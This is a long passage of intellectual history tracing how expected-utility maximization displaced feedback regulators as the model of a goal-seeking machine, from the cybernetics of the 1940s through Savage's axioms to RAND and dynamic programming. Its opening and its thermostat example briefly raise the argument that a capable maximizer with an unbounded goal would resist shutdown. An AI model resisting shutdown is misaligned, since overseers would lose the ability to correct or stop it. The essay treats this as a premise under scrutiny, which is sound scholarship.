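# How expected-utility maximization became the default model of an artificial agent

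## Two models of a goal-seeking machine in the 1940s

Expected-utility maximization is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible result of its actions a number, higher for results it prefers. It then takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each result by its probability. Economists and statisticians gave the rule its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s as a theory of how rational people choose. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later made it their standard description of an artificial agent. Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI is dangerous assume an agent of this kind, including the argument that a capable machine would resist shutdown.

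In the 1940s, engineers and physiologists worked with an alternative to expected-utility maximization as a mathematical model of a machine with a goal. In their model, a device measures its distance from a target state, acts to reduce that distance, and stops when it gets there. A thermostat is the usual example. The two models were published within two years of each other, and some of the people who developed them met regularly.

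### Purpose as negative feedback

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to make the word "purpose" respectable again in science with a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Rosenblueth was a physiologist at Harvard, Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bigelow was Wiener's partner in war research.

The idea came from work on anti-aircraft guns. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, the book that gave the new field its name, recalled that aircraft had become so fast that a gun had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived. He and Bigelow worked on an apparatus to predict that place. Because the problem involved a human gunner and a human pilot, they had to ask how people control their movements, and their answer was feedback. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system receives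 signals from the eyes and limbs about how far the hand is from the pencil, and the movement reduces that distance. The person does not command each muscle separately. If that was right, faulty feedback ought to produce a recognizable illness, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. He answered at once that there were such patients. Their condition is called purpose tremor and often occurs with injury to the cerebellum.

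Rosenblueth and colleagues study every object, animal or machine, from the outside, recording what goes in and what comes out and ignoring its inner structure. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A clock does not qualify because its hands move toward no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. They do count a target-seeking torpedo, since the margin of error between torpedo and target governs what the torpedo does next. This is negative feedback, in which signals from the goal hold back any output that would carry the torpedo past it. They are not quite consistent, however, because they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they keep a class of purposeful behaviour without it,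 such as the strike of a snake, which is over before the eye could correct it.

Feedback can include prediction. The essay gives the example of a cat, which runs toward the place where the mouse will be. The failure it warns about is instability. If a machine chasing a moving light turns too sharply, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The essay does not suggest that a machine might pursue its goal too well.

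### Choice as maximization

The maximizer came from economics. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* began from the traditional assumption that a consumer seeks as much utility, or satisfaction, as possible. Economists called such a person rational, but von Neumann and Morgenstern thought nobody had yet defined the word exactly. A more serious problem was that there was no accepted way to measure utility. A person can say that she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk without saying how strong each preference is.

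John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, proposed to solve this problem by asking about gambles. Suppose she can choose between a cup of coffee and a gamble that gives her tea with probability α and milk otherwise. If she has no preference between the two when α = 0.7, coffee lies seven-tenths of the way from milk to tea, so if milk counts as 0 and tea as 1, coffee counts as 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the comparison with heat themselves. Physicists too had begun with only the sense that one body feels warmer than another, and the theory of heat later made exact measurement possible.

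An assignment of numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, is a utility function. The book's axioms lay down when a person's preferences yield one that also works for gambles. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*:

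EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The sum is over all possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of o. A maximizer is an agent that chooses the action with the highest EU, or whose choices an observer can describe that way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed less for their treatment of utility than many later users did. They called it "mainly opportunistic" and allowed that a real person might be unable to rank some pairs of outcomes. Their book is mainly about situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, faces an ordinary maximum problem, because he controls everything except chance events such as the weather, which probability theory can handle. A trader's result also depends on other traders, who are reasoning about him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that this "is certainly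 no maximum problem", and they developed the theory of games to address it. AI researchers later adopted the Crusoe case, a lone agent in an uncertain world.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern held that nobody may treat a rational opponent's moves as mere statistics, but Wiener's predictor treated the enemy pilot's moves that way. Wiener granted that a pilot who used his chances like a good poker player would be very hard to hit, but he relied on combat strain, training and the physical limits of the aircraft to keep him predictable. In the end, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight.

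### A heated room

A thermostat connected to a room's heater is a regulator, a system that acts to shrink the gap between a measured quantity and a chosen value, and stops when the gap is gone. The chosen value, here 20 degrees, is the setpoint. (The 1943 essay contains the idea but doesn't use the word or mention a thermostat.) If the same heater were instead connected to a machine whose utility function is the temperature, 21 degrees would have higher utility than 20, and 40 higher than 21.

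| Room temperature | Thermostat with setpoint 20 | Machine with utility equal to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 17 degrees | heater on | heater on |
| 20 degrees | heater off | heater on |
| 23 degrees | heater off until the room has cooled | heater on |

In a cold room no observer could tell the two apart. They differ only once the room reaches 20 degrees.

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and the controls allow two actions, one of which has an uncertain outcome. Leaving the boiler alone keeps the room at 20. Forcing the boiler brings the room to 30 degrees with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it breaks the boiler and the room falls to 10. For the machine whose utility equals the temperature, leaving the boiler alone has an expected utility of 20 and forcing it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26, so the machine forces it. The thermostat leaves the boiler alone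 because the room is already at its set temperature.

It is easy, however, to write the thermostat's goal as a utility function too:

U(T) = −(T − 20)²

This function is the squared error with a minus sign in front. It equals 0 at 20 degrees and −9 at both 17 and 23. Leaving the boiler alone now scores 0, and forcing it scores 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−100) = −100, so a maximizer with this function leaves the boiler alone, just as the thermostat does. The rewriting would not have shocked the cyberneticians. Wiener reports that he and Bigelow found their best predictor by writing down its mean squared error and solving for the apparatus that minimized it, and he thought the method put engineering design on a far more scientific basis. Control engineers later made this sort of optimization the core of their subject.

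So whether mathematics can call a system an optimizer does not settle much. What matters in practice is that the squared-error function has a top, and an attainable one. At 20 degrees the machine has everything the function can give, and no further action improves on it. The function U(T) = T has no top. After 30 degrees comes 31, and more fuel, a bigger boiler and a locked window all raise the score. Expected-utility theory does not favour the second function over the first. It accepts any consistent preferences, whether for a mild room or for unlimited heat. An argument that maximizers are dangerous therefore needs a premise about what sort of utility function a machine will have, in addition to the premise that it will have one. (Even the mild goal becomes less tidy if the machine is unsure of its thermometer, since it might then go on working to make certain.)

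The two devices also work differently inside. A thermostat compares one reading with one number. To calculate expected utilities, a machine needs a list of actions, forecasts of their results and probabilities. The thermostat has none of these, so the formula for it describes its behaviour but not how it works.

### What "model of an agent" can mean

The phrase "model of an agent" is confusing partly because of that gap between behaviour and workings. People use it for at least four different claims.

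A model can be a description of behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose is one, since it rests on how an observer may interpret what an object does. A model can also be a norm for how an agent ought to choose. Evidence against a description may not count against a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected-utility theory predicts people's real choices badly in many situations, but that this does not settle whether people should choose by it. A model can also be a design that someone builds from. The target-seeking torpedo was a regulator by design, because its engineers built the feedback loop into it. Finally, a model can be a prediction that sufficiently capable future machines will end up behaving as maximizers, whether or not anybody designed them to.

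These claims need different support. A proof that orderly preferences always fit some utility function may help a philosopher defend the norm, but it does not show what engineers will build. It supports the prediction only if we also assume that capable machines will have orderly preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were already mixing the two senses when they presented maximizing utility both as something economists were trying to describe exactly and as what it means to act rationally. They anticipated the objection that ordinary people conduct their affairs hazily, without measuring their utilities. They replied that people are just as hazy about light and heat, which physicists had to measure anyway. This is a good defence of measurement, but it does less to show that ordinary people are maximizing anything.

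### The Macy conferences

The people behind the two models knew each other and attended the same meetings, so ignorance of the alternative cannot explain why one model won. Wiener recalled that he and von Neumann together called a meeting in Princeton, in the late winter of 1943–44, for everyone interested in what soon became cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held ten conferences on the subject. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, which draws on historians' accounts, places Wiener, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, von Neumann and Leonard Savage in the core group at the first conference, in New York in March 1946. The archive record for McCulloch's *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* also lists Savage, the statistician who would soon extend expected utility to cases in which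 nobody knows the odds. Von Neumann opened that conference with a talk on digital computers, and in the next session Wiener spoke on self-regulating mechanisms and Rosenblueth on purposive behaviour.

The two models came into direct conflict in 1951, at the eighth conference, when Savage presented his decision theory with its single scale of utility. Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the meeting, objected that real decisions seldom reduce to one dimension. Savage attacked the physicist Donald MacKay's suggestion that automata might learn by using random strategies, saying that randomness could only make them worse at solving problems. Randomizing offers no advantage to a maximizer that faces only nature, with no opponent, because a random mixture of actions never has a higher expected utility than the best action in the mixture. Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped attending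 by then.

Looking back on the first nine conferences, McCulloch recalled that the psychiatrists in the group had wanted a common measure for human desires, like the economists' utility. He answered that six neurons, arranged as three linked chains of negative feedback, are enough to make an organism that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He added that if the wiring were random, this would happen half the time. No utility function fits such an organism, because the number for A would have to be larger than itself. A set of small regulators can therefore form an organism that is not a maximizer. A decision theorist could reply that the organism chooses badly, which would defend utility maximization as a standard for good choices while conceding that it doesn't describe how this organism chooses.

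The participants probably did not make much of the conflict. In a count reproduced by the American Society for Cybernetics, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy found only one discussion of the theory of games across all ten conferences. At the time, anyone looking for a model of a machine with a goal had good reason to choose the regulator, because steering engines, gun-pointing machinery and torpedoes already worked by feedback, while the maximizer was a model of people who trade and gamble. Why did those who later tried to work out what an advanced machine would do start from the maximizer?

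## The axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage, 1944–1954

In the second edition of their book, in 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few plausible-looking rules behaves as if maximizing expected utility. This gave the maximizer an advantage over the regulator, because nobody had a comparable proof that a sensible agent must be a regulator. The timing was odd, because the book brought back measurable utility almost as soon as economists had got rid of it. Quiggin (2002) points out in *Expected utility* that they had spent the 1930s and 1940s rebuilding their subject on preferences alone so that they could do without it.

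### The theorem

The objects of choice are gambles. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N may be sure things or further gambles. In their modern form the axioms are:

1. Completeness: for any gambles L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M for the agent, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
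3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M for certain and pL + (1 − p)N.
4. Independence: for any N and any p above zero, the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to pM + (1 − p)N.

Continuity excludes an agent for whom some outcome is infinitely bad. Someone who prefers a pound to a penny, and a penny to death, must prefer a gamble between the pound and death to a certain penny if the risk of death is small enough. Independence rests on the idea that when two gambles include the same outcome with the same probability, that shared part should not affect the choice between them.

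The theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list of axioms did not contain independence. The nearest equivalent on the list, which *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) reprints, is a rule that if v is better than u, any gamble between the two is better than u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got the rest of independence by treating two things as equal whenever the agent is indifferent between them, so that one can replace the other inside any gamble. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces the explicit condition to several people in the late 1940s. Two of them, the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash, published it in 1950.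 Critics, beginning with the French economist Maurice Allais, soon made it the most disputed of the four axioms.

An example shows how the axioms produce utilities. A woman has savings of $1,000 and could end up with nothing, $1,000 or $10,000. By convention, the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of $10,000 is 1. She can exchange her savings for a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability p and otherwise leaves her with nothing. At p = 0.2 she refuses, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. At p = 0.5 she accepts. The continuity axiom implies that at some p between these values she doesn't mind either way. If that p is 0.3, the utility of $1,000 is 0.3.

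With this number we can predict choices she has not yet made. Gamble A pays $1,000 or $10,000 with equal chances. Gamble B pays $10,000 with probability 0.62 and nothing otherwise. By independence, we may replace the $1,000 in A with the gamble she regards as equal to it, a 0.3 chance of $10,000. A then gives her a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 chance of $10,000. This is higher than B's 0.62, so she should take A, even though B pays more on average ($6,200 against $5,500). To prove the theorem, we make this replacement for every outcome. Each gamble then becomes a single chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the agent prefers the gamble with the larger chance of the best.

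If we multiply the utilities 0, 0.3 and 1 by 50 and add 10, we get 10, 25 and 60, and A still beats B, by 42.5 to 41. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant preserves her ranking of all gambles, and no other rescaling does. So it is meaningless to say that $10,000 has twice the utility of some other sum, or that one person's utility exceeds another's. But we can say that, for this woman, the step from nothing to $1,000 is three-sevenths as big as the step from $1,000 to $10,000, because that ratio is the same on every such scale.

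### What "as if" means

We assigned A a utility of 0.65 because of choices she had already made, so that utility is not her reason for choosing A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose average it is legitimate to take.

A person may decide by arithmetic, by gut feeling or by asking her sister. As long as her choices fit the axioms, they maximize the expected value of some utility function. The theorem is about the pattern of choices, not how they are made. A machine that looked up every choice in a table would therefore be a maximizer if the entries were consistent with the axioms, while a machine that stored a utility function but had a faulty multiplier might not be. Much of the later argument about AI would be about whether capable machines satisfy the axioms.

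### Wald's decision problem

The gambles discussed so far had known probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took to be frequencies in a long run of trials. Most decisions have to be made without known probabilities. Statisticians had been working on how to make them, and the Second World War made the question urgent.

In early 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy complained to the statistician Allen Wallis about how many shells it took to compare two methods of firing. He argued that a seasoned officer could often see which method was better after a few hundred rounds, while the statisticians went on for thousands. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman guessed that a test could use fewer rounds if the experimenter decided after each one whether to stop, and in April Abraham Wald devised such a test. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, treats the episode as part of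 a larger change. Since 1939 Wald had been recasting statistical problems as choices among actions, with errors weighted by the losses they cause.

A decision problem in Wald's sense has four parts: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a loss function that assigns a loss to each action in each state, and an experiment whose result depends on the state. Suppose a navy must accept or reject a batch of shells that is either sound or faulty. Accepting a faulty batch has a loss of 10, rejecting a sound one has a loss of 5, and a correct decision has no loss. The experiment is to fire one shell, which goes off with probability 0.9 if the batch is sound and 0.4 if it is faulty. The navy must choose a rule for turning the result into an action.

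| Rule | Expected loss if sound | Expected loss if faulty | Average if one batch in five is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Always reject | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept only if the shell goes off | 0.5 | 4 | 1.2 |

The last column is an expected utility with the sign changed, and calculating it requires a probability that the batch is faulty. Wald thought that a statistician often has no such probability. For those cases he tentatively suggested the minimax rule, which is to make the worst expected loss as small as possible. Among the options that don't involve tossing a coin, this rule selects accepting only if the shell goes off, because the worst expected loss is then 4, compared with 10 and 5 for the others. Wald compared the situation to one of von Neumann's games, with Nature as the opponent. He granted that Nature can hardly want to hurt anybody, but thought it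 not unreasonable to act as if it did.

Wald also proved a result in 1947 that favoured the other approach. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, for any decision rule there is one at least as good that somebody could have reached by assigning probabilities to the states and minimizing average loss. So even a statistician who refuses to assign probabilities has no reason to choose a rule that could not be reached this way. Wald insisted that the probabilities were only a mathematical tool. Other statisticians disliked the whole programme. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent of them, wrote in 1955 that in drawing inferences "we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments".

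### Savage's acts and states

Wald died in a plane crash in December 1950, and Leonard Savage took up the project. Savage had been von Neumann's assistant in Princeton and had worked alongside Wald during the war. *Uncertainty goes mainstream* (Zappia, 2023) quotes a letter in which Savage recalled that his main idea came to him in early 1949, while he was lecturing at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics in Chicago. The idea was that one could perhaps derive probabilities from a person's preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities. Tjalling Koopmans, the Commission's director, was so taken with it that he called a seminar on it for the next morning. Savage resented the seminar. Koopmans told him he was notorious for neglecting his own good ideas and made him promise to report on this one in public.

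The result was *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Its basic terms are acts, states and consequences, which Savage had already applied in 1951 to the decision whether to carry an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain, and the example gives no probability for either. An act assigns a consequence to each state. For example, leaving the umbrella at home means getting soaked if it rains and not having to carry it if it doesn't.

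The main condition on preferences is the sure-thing principle. If a person would prefer act f to act g on learning that it will rain, and would also prefer f to g on learning that it won't, she should prefer f to g before she finds out. The theorem uses a stricter form of the principle. If two acts have the same consequence when some event happens, her preference between them must not depend on what that consequence is. This is the independence condition restated for an agent who is not given probabilities.

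In Savage's theory, a person's choices between bets reveal her probabilities. For example, she might be offered a choice between $100 if it rains and $100 if a ticket drawn from a hundred, numbered 1 to 100, is 30 or lower. She must regard all the tickets as equally likely to be drawn, which she shows by not caring which single ticket she bets on. If she is indifferent between the two bets, her probability of rain is 0.3. One of Savage's axioms is that her preference between such bets must stay the same when the prize changes. Another is, in effect, that she can divide the states finely enough to make these comparisons as exact as she likes.

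Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms has a single probability function P, and a utility function U fixed except for its scale and zero point, such that she prefers the act f with the higher value of

EU(f) = Σ P(E) · U(f(E))

The sum runs over a set of events E, exactly one of which will happen, and f(E) is what the act yields if E happens. Suppose walking dry and unencumbered has utility 1, walking dry with an umbrella 0.8, and getting soaked 0. If her probability of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 and taking it has 0.8, so she takes it. If her probability were 0.1, leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.9, so she would leave it.

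Savage inferred both probabilities and utilities from the same evidence, which was how people said they would choose in a precisely described case. He would not ask them how probable they thought something was, since their answer might have nothing to do with how they would act. He thought watching real choices was too expensive, and no two situations are ever quite the same. His method made subjective probability respectable to economists who distrusted introspection, though it still relied on what people reported about themselves.

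The umbrella example works because it leaves out nearly everything. How bad it is to get soaked depends on whether she is on her way to a job interview, what the job would lead to, and so on indefinitely. Savage noted that one could, "in a highly idealized sense", regard a whole life as one decision about which maxims to follow, but he called the idea "manifestly far-fetched". He therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which the agent lists only the states and consequences that matter to her decision. But "soaked" then stands for a bundle of further gambles rather than a final consequence. Her numbers for the small world are right only if they agree with those she would have reached with a more detailed list, and her consistency within the small world does not ensure that they do. Giocoli calls the notion of small worlds "highly debatable" and compares it to a protected reserve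 for axioms too strict to survive elsewhere.

The economist George Shackle made a related objection at the time. As Zappia recounts, Shackle argued that probabilities make sense only when a person has a complete list of what might happen, and that people have no such list for the decisions that matter most to them, which they often make only once. Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes had each argued in 1921 that some uncertainty does not reduce to definite numbers. Savage was less dogmatic about this than many of his followers. He wrote that he sometimes did not know his own mind well enough to act on an expected loss, and he recommended Wald's minimax rule as a fallback.

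### Sure losses

Savage defended his axioms as a way "to police my own decisions for consistency". A blunter defence is that people who violate such axioms can lose money whatever happens.

McCulloch imagined an organism that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with item C and $100, it will pay a little, say $1, to exchange C for B, because it prefers B. It then pays $1 to exchange B for A, and another $1 to exchange A for C. It now has $97 and the item it started with. After thirty-three rounds it has $1 and still owns C. This scheme, called a money pump, works only on an agent that will pay for each exchange, considers each offer separately, and meets a trader who knows its preferences. An agent that could foresee the whole series of trades might refuse the first one, so the example suggests that cyclic preferences are foolish but doesn't prove that an agent with them will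 end up poor.

A similar argument about beliefs, called a Dutch book, goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay on probability came out in 1931, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who published his version in 1937. Both identified a person's degree of belief with the bets she will accept. Suppose she regards $60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and also for one that pays $100 if it does not. A bookmaker sells her both for $120. Exactly one will pay, so she loses $20 whatever the weather. If her prices were $40 each, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $80 and collect $100, and she would again lose $20. She is safe only if the two prices add up to $100, which means that her probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1. Other sets of bets guarantee her a loss if she violates the other laws of probability. De Finetti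 called the avoidance of such sure losses coherence, and held that the whole calculus of probability can be deduced from it alone.

A person can be coherent and still be wrong. If one bet pays $100 when it rains and another pays $100 when it doesn't, someone who prices the first at $1 and the second at $99 is coherent, even during a monsoon.

### Samuelson changes his mind

Paul Samuelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was not convinced by the axioms at first. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reports that he wrote three papers attacking them between mid-April and early May 1950. One of his targets was Friedman and Savage's explanation of why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which relied on a utility curve for money that bends one way and then the other. Heukelom thinks Samuelson was accusing them of acting like Ptolemaic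 astronomers, who added circles to circles to save a theory that did not fit the motions of the planets.

Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak debated the matter in letters between May and September. In *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, a short summary of Moscati's article, Cunningham (2017) identifies the sentence of Savage's that finally worked. Savage wrote that if action II never has a worse consequence than action I, and has a better one in some possible event, "any sane preferer would prefer II to I".

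Savage's sentence looks obvious, but independence follows from it quickly. Suppose the outcomes of two actions depend on the toss of a weighted coin. On tails, both actions give N. On heads, action I gives L and action II gives M, which the agent prefers to L. Action II is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent must prefer it, as independence requires. The argument also assumes that the agent values L and M in the same way whatever it would have received on tails, even when L and M are themselves unresolved gambles. Anyone who rejects independence will reject that assumption, and can still accept Savage's sentence for final consequences.

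By 1952 Samuelson was a firm supporter, and Savage had shifted from describing how people gamble and insure to asking what a reasonable person ought to do. But Heukelom notes that in May of that year Robert Solow, another MIT economist, suggested in a letter that he and many others were still sceptical.

### A failure in statistics

Readers of *The Foundations of Statistics* remember its first seven chapters, which contain the theorem. Savage wrote them as preparation for the rest of the book, in which he meant to show that the standard methods of statisticians who rejected subjective probability were sound decisions. He planned to use Wald's minimax rule to connect his theory to those methods. Under this rule, scientists who disagree about the probabilities can still compromise on the action that minimizes the largest loss to any one of them.

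Giocoli finds that the plan partly succeeded for estimating a single value but failed for interval estimation, in which a statistician reports a range of values and how far to trust it. Someone who has to act needs a single value, and Savage concluded that a range could at most satisfy idle curiosity. The book ends soon afterwards, without a conclusion. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage admitted that he had not delivered the justification he had promised, and wrote that only Freud could explain how the promise had survived so many revisions of the manuscript.

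Economists nevertheless adopted the theorem within a few years, though most statisticians kept their old methods. Economists turned a rule for statisticians into a description of how buyers, investors and firms behave. Giocoli calls their adoption of the theorem a puzzle and does not claim to have solved it. Rival rules for choosing without probabilities lost out. Zappia reports that these rules seemed ad hoc because they did not rest on postulates of rational behaviour, but Giocoli points out that Luce and Raiffa's widely read survey of 1957 set out axioms for them as well, so a lack of axioms cannot explain why they lost.

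Zappia gives much of the credit to Koopmans and the Cowles Commission. At a 1955 conference on business expectations in Pittsburgh, in a session with Shackle's theory on the programme, Koopmans complained that Savage's system deserved more attention. In 1957 he presented Savage's theory as the leading example of what economics could gain from axioms, and described its postulates as seemingly unobjectionable. Giocoli conjectures that business schools also helped, but says this still needs checking against old reading lists and syllabuses. After the war, several American schools used Ford Foundation money to hire economists and statisticians to teach management as a science. A manager deciding whether to launch a product has opinions but usually no long-run frequencies to go on, and the new theory gave her a way to use those opinions.

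His other conjecture is about what economists had come to mean by "rational". They had once meant the reasoned pursuit of self-interest, but by the 1950s they increasingly meant consistency. They had already imposed formal conditions on preferences and choices, and Savage did the same for beliefs, which economists had until then mostly left to psychologists. The axioms don't refer to human beings, and Giocoli observes that once rationality means only consistency, economists can apply the idea of an agent to a committee or a machine as readily as to a person.

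## RAND, dynamic programming and decision analysis, 1946–1968

After the war, the US Air Force paid a large staff of mathematicians, engineers and economists to answer practical questions such as which aircraft to buy. They could not answer these from a theorem about consistent preferences alone, and some of them turned maximization from a theory of rational choice into a way of calculating what to do.

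RAND's name is short for "research and development". *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a report from CSBA, a Washington defence institute, dates its start to December 1945, when the Army Air Forces set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Scientists had produced new radars and the atomic bomb during the war, and General Henry Arnold wanted some of them to keep working full time on military problems. RAND's official task was to recommend weapons and techniques for intercontinental air war. In 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation with 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million. By 1962 it had 1,100 employees and a budget of over $20 million.

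Much of RAND's early ambition came from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had run a wartime panel on applied mathematics. He hoped for a general theory of "military worth", meaning the largest excess of return over cost. Physicists and engineers had little experience of measuring value, so in September 1947 RAND held a conference to find out whether social scientists could help. The next year it opened an economics department under Charles Hitch. Von Neumann, Nash and the economist Kenneth Arrow consulted for RAND. Daniel Ellsberg, who would soon challenge Savage's axioms with a puzzle about urns, joined later as an analyst.

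### Linear programming

George Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the Air Force at the Pentagon before moving to RAND in 1952, worked on plans with thousands of interdependent quantities. His method, linear programming, finds the cheapest or most productive plan when every cost and requirement is proportional to the amounts used.

Suppose a portion of flour costs 2 cents and supplies 3 units of energy and 1 of protein, while a portion of beans costs 3 cents and supplies 1 unit of energy and 2 of protein. A person needs 12 units of energy and 9 of protein a day. Meeting both requirements would cost 18 cents with flour alone and 36 cents with beans alone, but three portions of each meet them exactly for 15 cents. If such a problem has a best plan, some best plan is at a corner, a point where enough of the limits meet to fix every quantity. Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from one corner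 to a neighbouring one as long as the cost keeps falling.

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht recounts a real diet problem of this sort in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of the book, gives one solution: flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, for less than $40 a year. Taste was not a requirement. Kun (2026), another reviewer, notes that a team of human "computers" spent 120 person-days applying the simplex method to such a diet by hand. The exercise showed that the method worked, and the labor it required helped Dantzig argue for money to build digital machines.

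A linear program of this kind has an objective but no gambles, so its users did not need Savage's axioms or anyone's utilities.

### Bellman's equation

Richard Bellman, a Stanford mathematician who spent the summer of 1949 at RAND, brought uncertainty into this work. Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* reprints Bellman's recollection that he asked a colleague, Edwin Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and that Paxson suggested decisions made in several stages. Bellman claimed that he named his method dynamic programming to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". But Bellman dated the choice to 1950 and had the name in print by 1952, and Wilson didn't take office until 1953.

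The obvious way to plan several decisions is to list every possible sequence and compare the results. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this demands far too much information. A decision maker needs only a policy, a rule that gives the next decision for whatever state she finds herself in. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the later decisions of an optimal policy must be the best ones available from the state it led to. In modern notation, with a payoff at each stage, this becomes

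f_N(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + f_{N−1}(s′)]

Here f_N(s) is the highest expected total payoff an agent can get from state s with N decisions left, and f_0 is zero. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r is the payoff for that transition. The sum is over all possible next states. One solves the equation for one decision left, uses the answer to solve it for two, and so on.

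One of Bellman's examples concerns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a single fragile machine. He had encountered its equation in a study of repeated bombing strikes, so the machine presumably stood in for a bomber force. Suppose Anaconda holds 100 kilograms of gold and Bonanza 200. A successful dig brings up half of the gold left in the mine. The machine survives a dig in Anaconda with probability 0.9 and in Bonanza with probability 0.5. If it breaks, it brings up nothing and never works again.

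With only one dig left, Anaconda offers 0.9 × 50 = 45 kilograms on average and Bonanza 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the owner should choose Bonanza. With two digs left:

- If she starts in Anaconda and the machine survives, she has 50 kilograms, and the mines hold 50 and 200. Her best last dig is in Bonanza, worth 50. The plan is worth 0.9 × (50 + 50) = 90.
- If she starts in Bonanza and the machine survives, she has 100 kilograms, and the mines hold 100 each. Her best last dig is in Anaconda, worth 45. The plan is worth 0.5 × (100 + 45) = 72.5.

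She should therefore start in Anaconda, although Bonanza is the better choice for a single dig. It is better to leave the dangerous dig until last, when the machine won't be needed again.

Twenty digs allow more than a million sequences of mines, but the state depends only on how often the machine has dug in each mine, which leaves 210 cases to work out. This reduction shrinks as the number of variables grows. Ten variables with a hundred possible values each make 10²⁰ states, an obstacle Bellman later named the curse of dimensionality.

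Researchers now call a problem with this structure a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and payoffs, or "rewards", and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Expected value became part of dynamic programming largely as a convention. Bellman wrote that when outcomes are uncertain, it is generally meaningless to speak of maximizing the return, and "we must agree" to use some average of it. He offered no axioms, and his gold-mining example averages gold rather than utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would justify that calculation only for an owner whose utility rises in proportion to the gold, and many owners would accept less gold on average to reduce the risk of a broken machine.

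Bellman also realized that a policy is what a control engineer wants, a rule for what to do given the system's condition and the time left. He described it as a mathematical form of feedback control, and was annoyed with himself for having missed the connection for several years. This connection led to the field of optimal control. A thermostat also has a policy in this sense, but its designer can write the rule directly, without Bellman's calculation.

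### Paxson's bomber

Bellman defined an optimal policy as the most advantageous one according to "some preassigned criterion". His colleague Paxson, who had set him to work on the subject, had to supply such a criterion for a real decision.

Paxson had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force in England before he joined RAND in 1947 to lead a study of strategic bombing. His team tried to put every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations. Some of the results were poor. CSBA reports that the team's theory of air combat gave an interceptor in a certain position a 60 per cent chance of shooting down a bomber, when the wartime figure was 2 per cent. As an Air Force deadline approached, Paxson narrowed the question to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed four-year budget. The March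 1950 report covered about 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

It judged aircraft by damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost.

| Quantity to maximize | Best aircraft |
|---|---|
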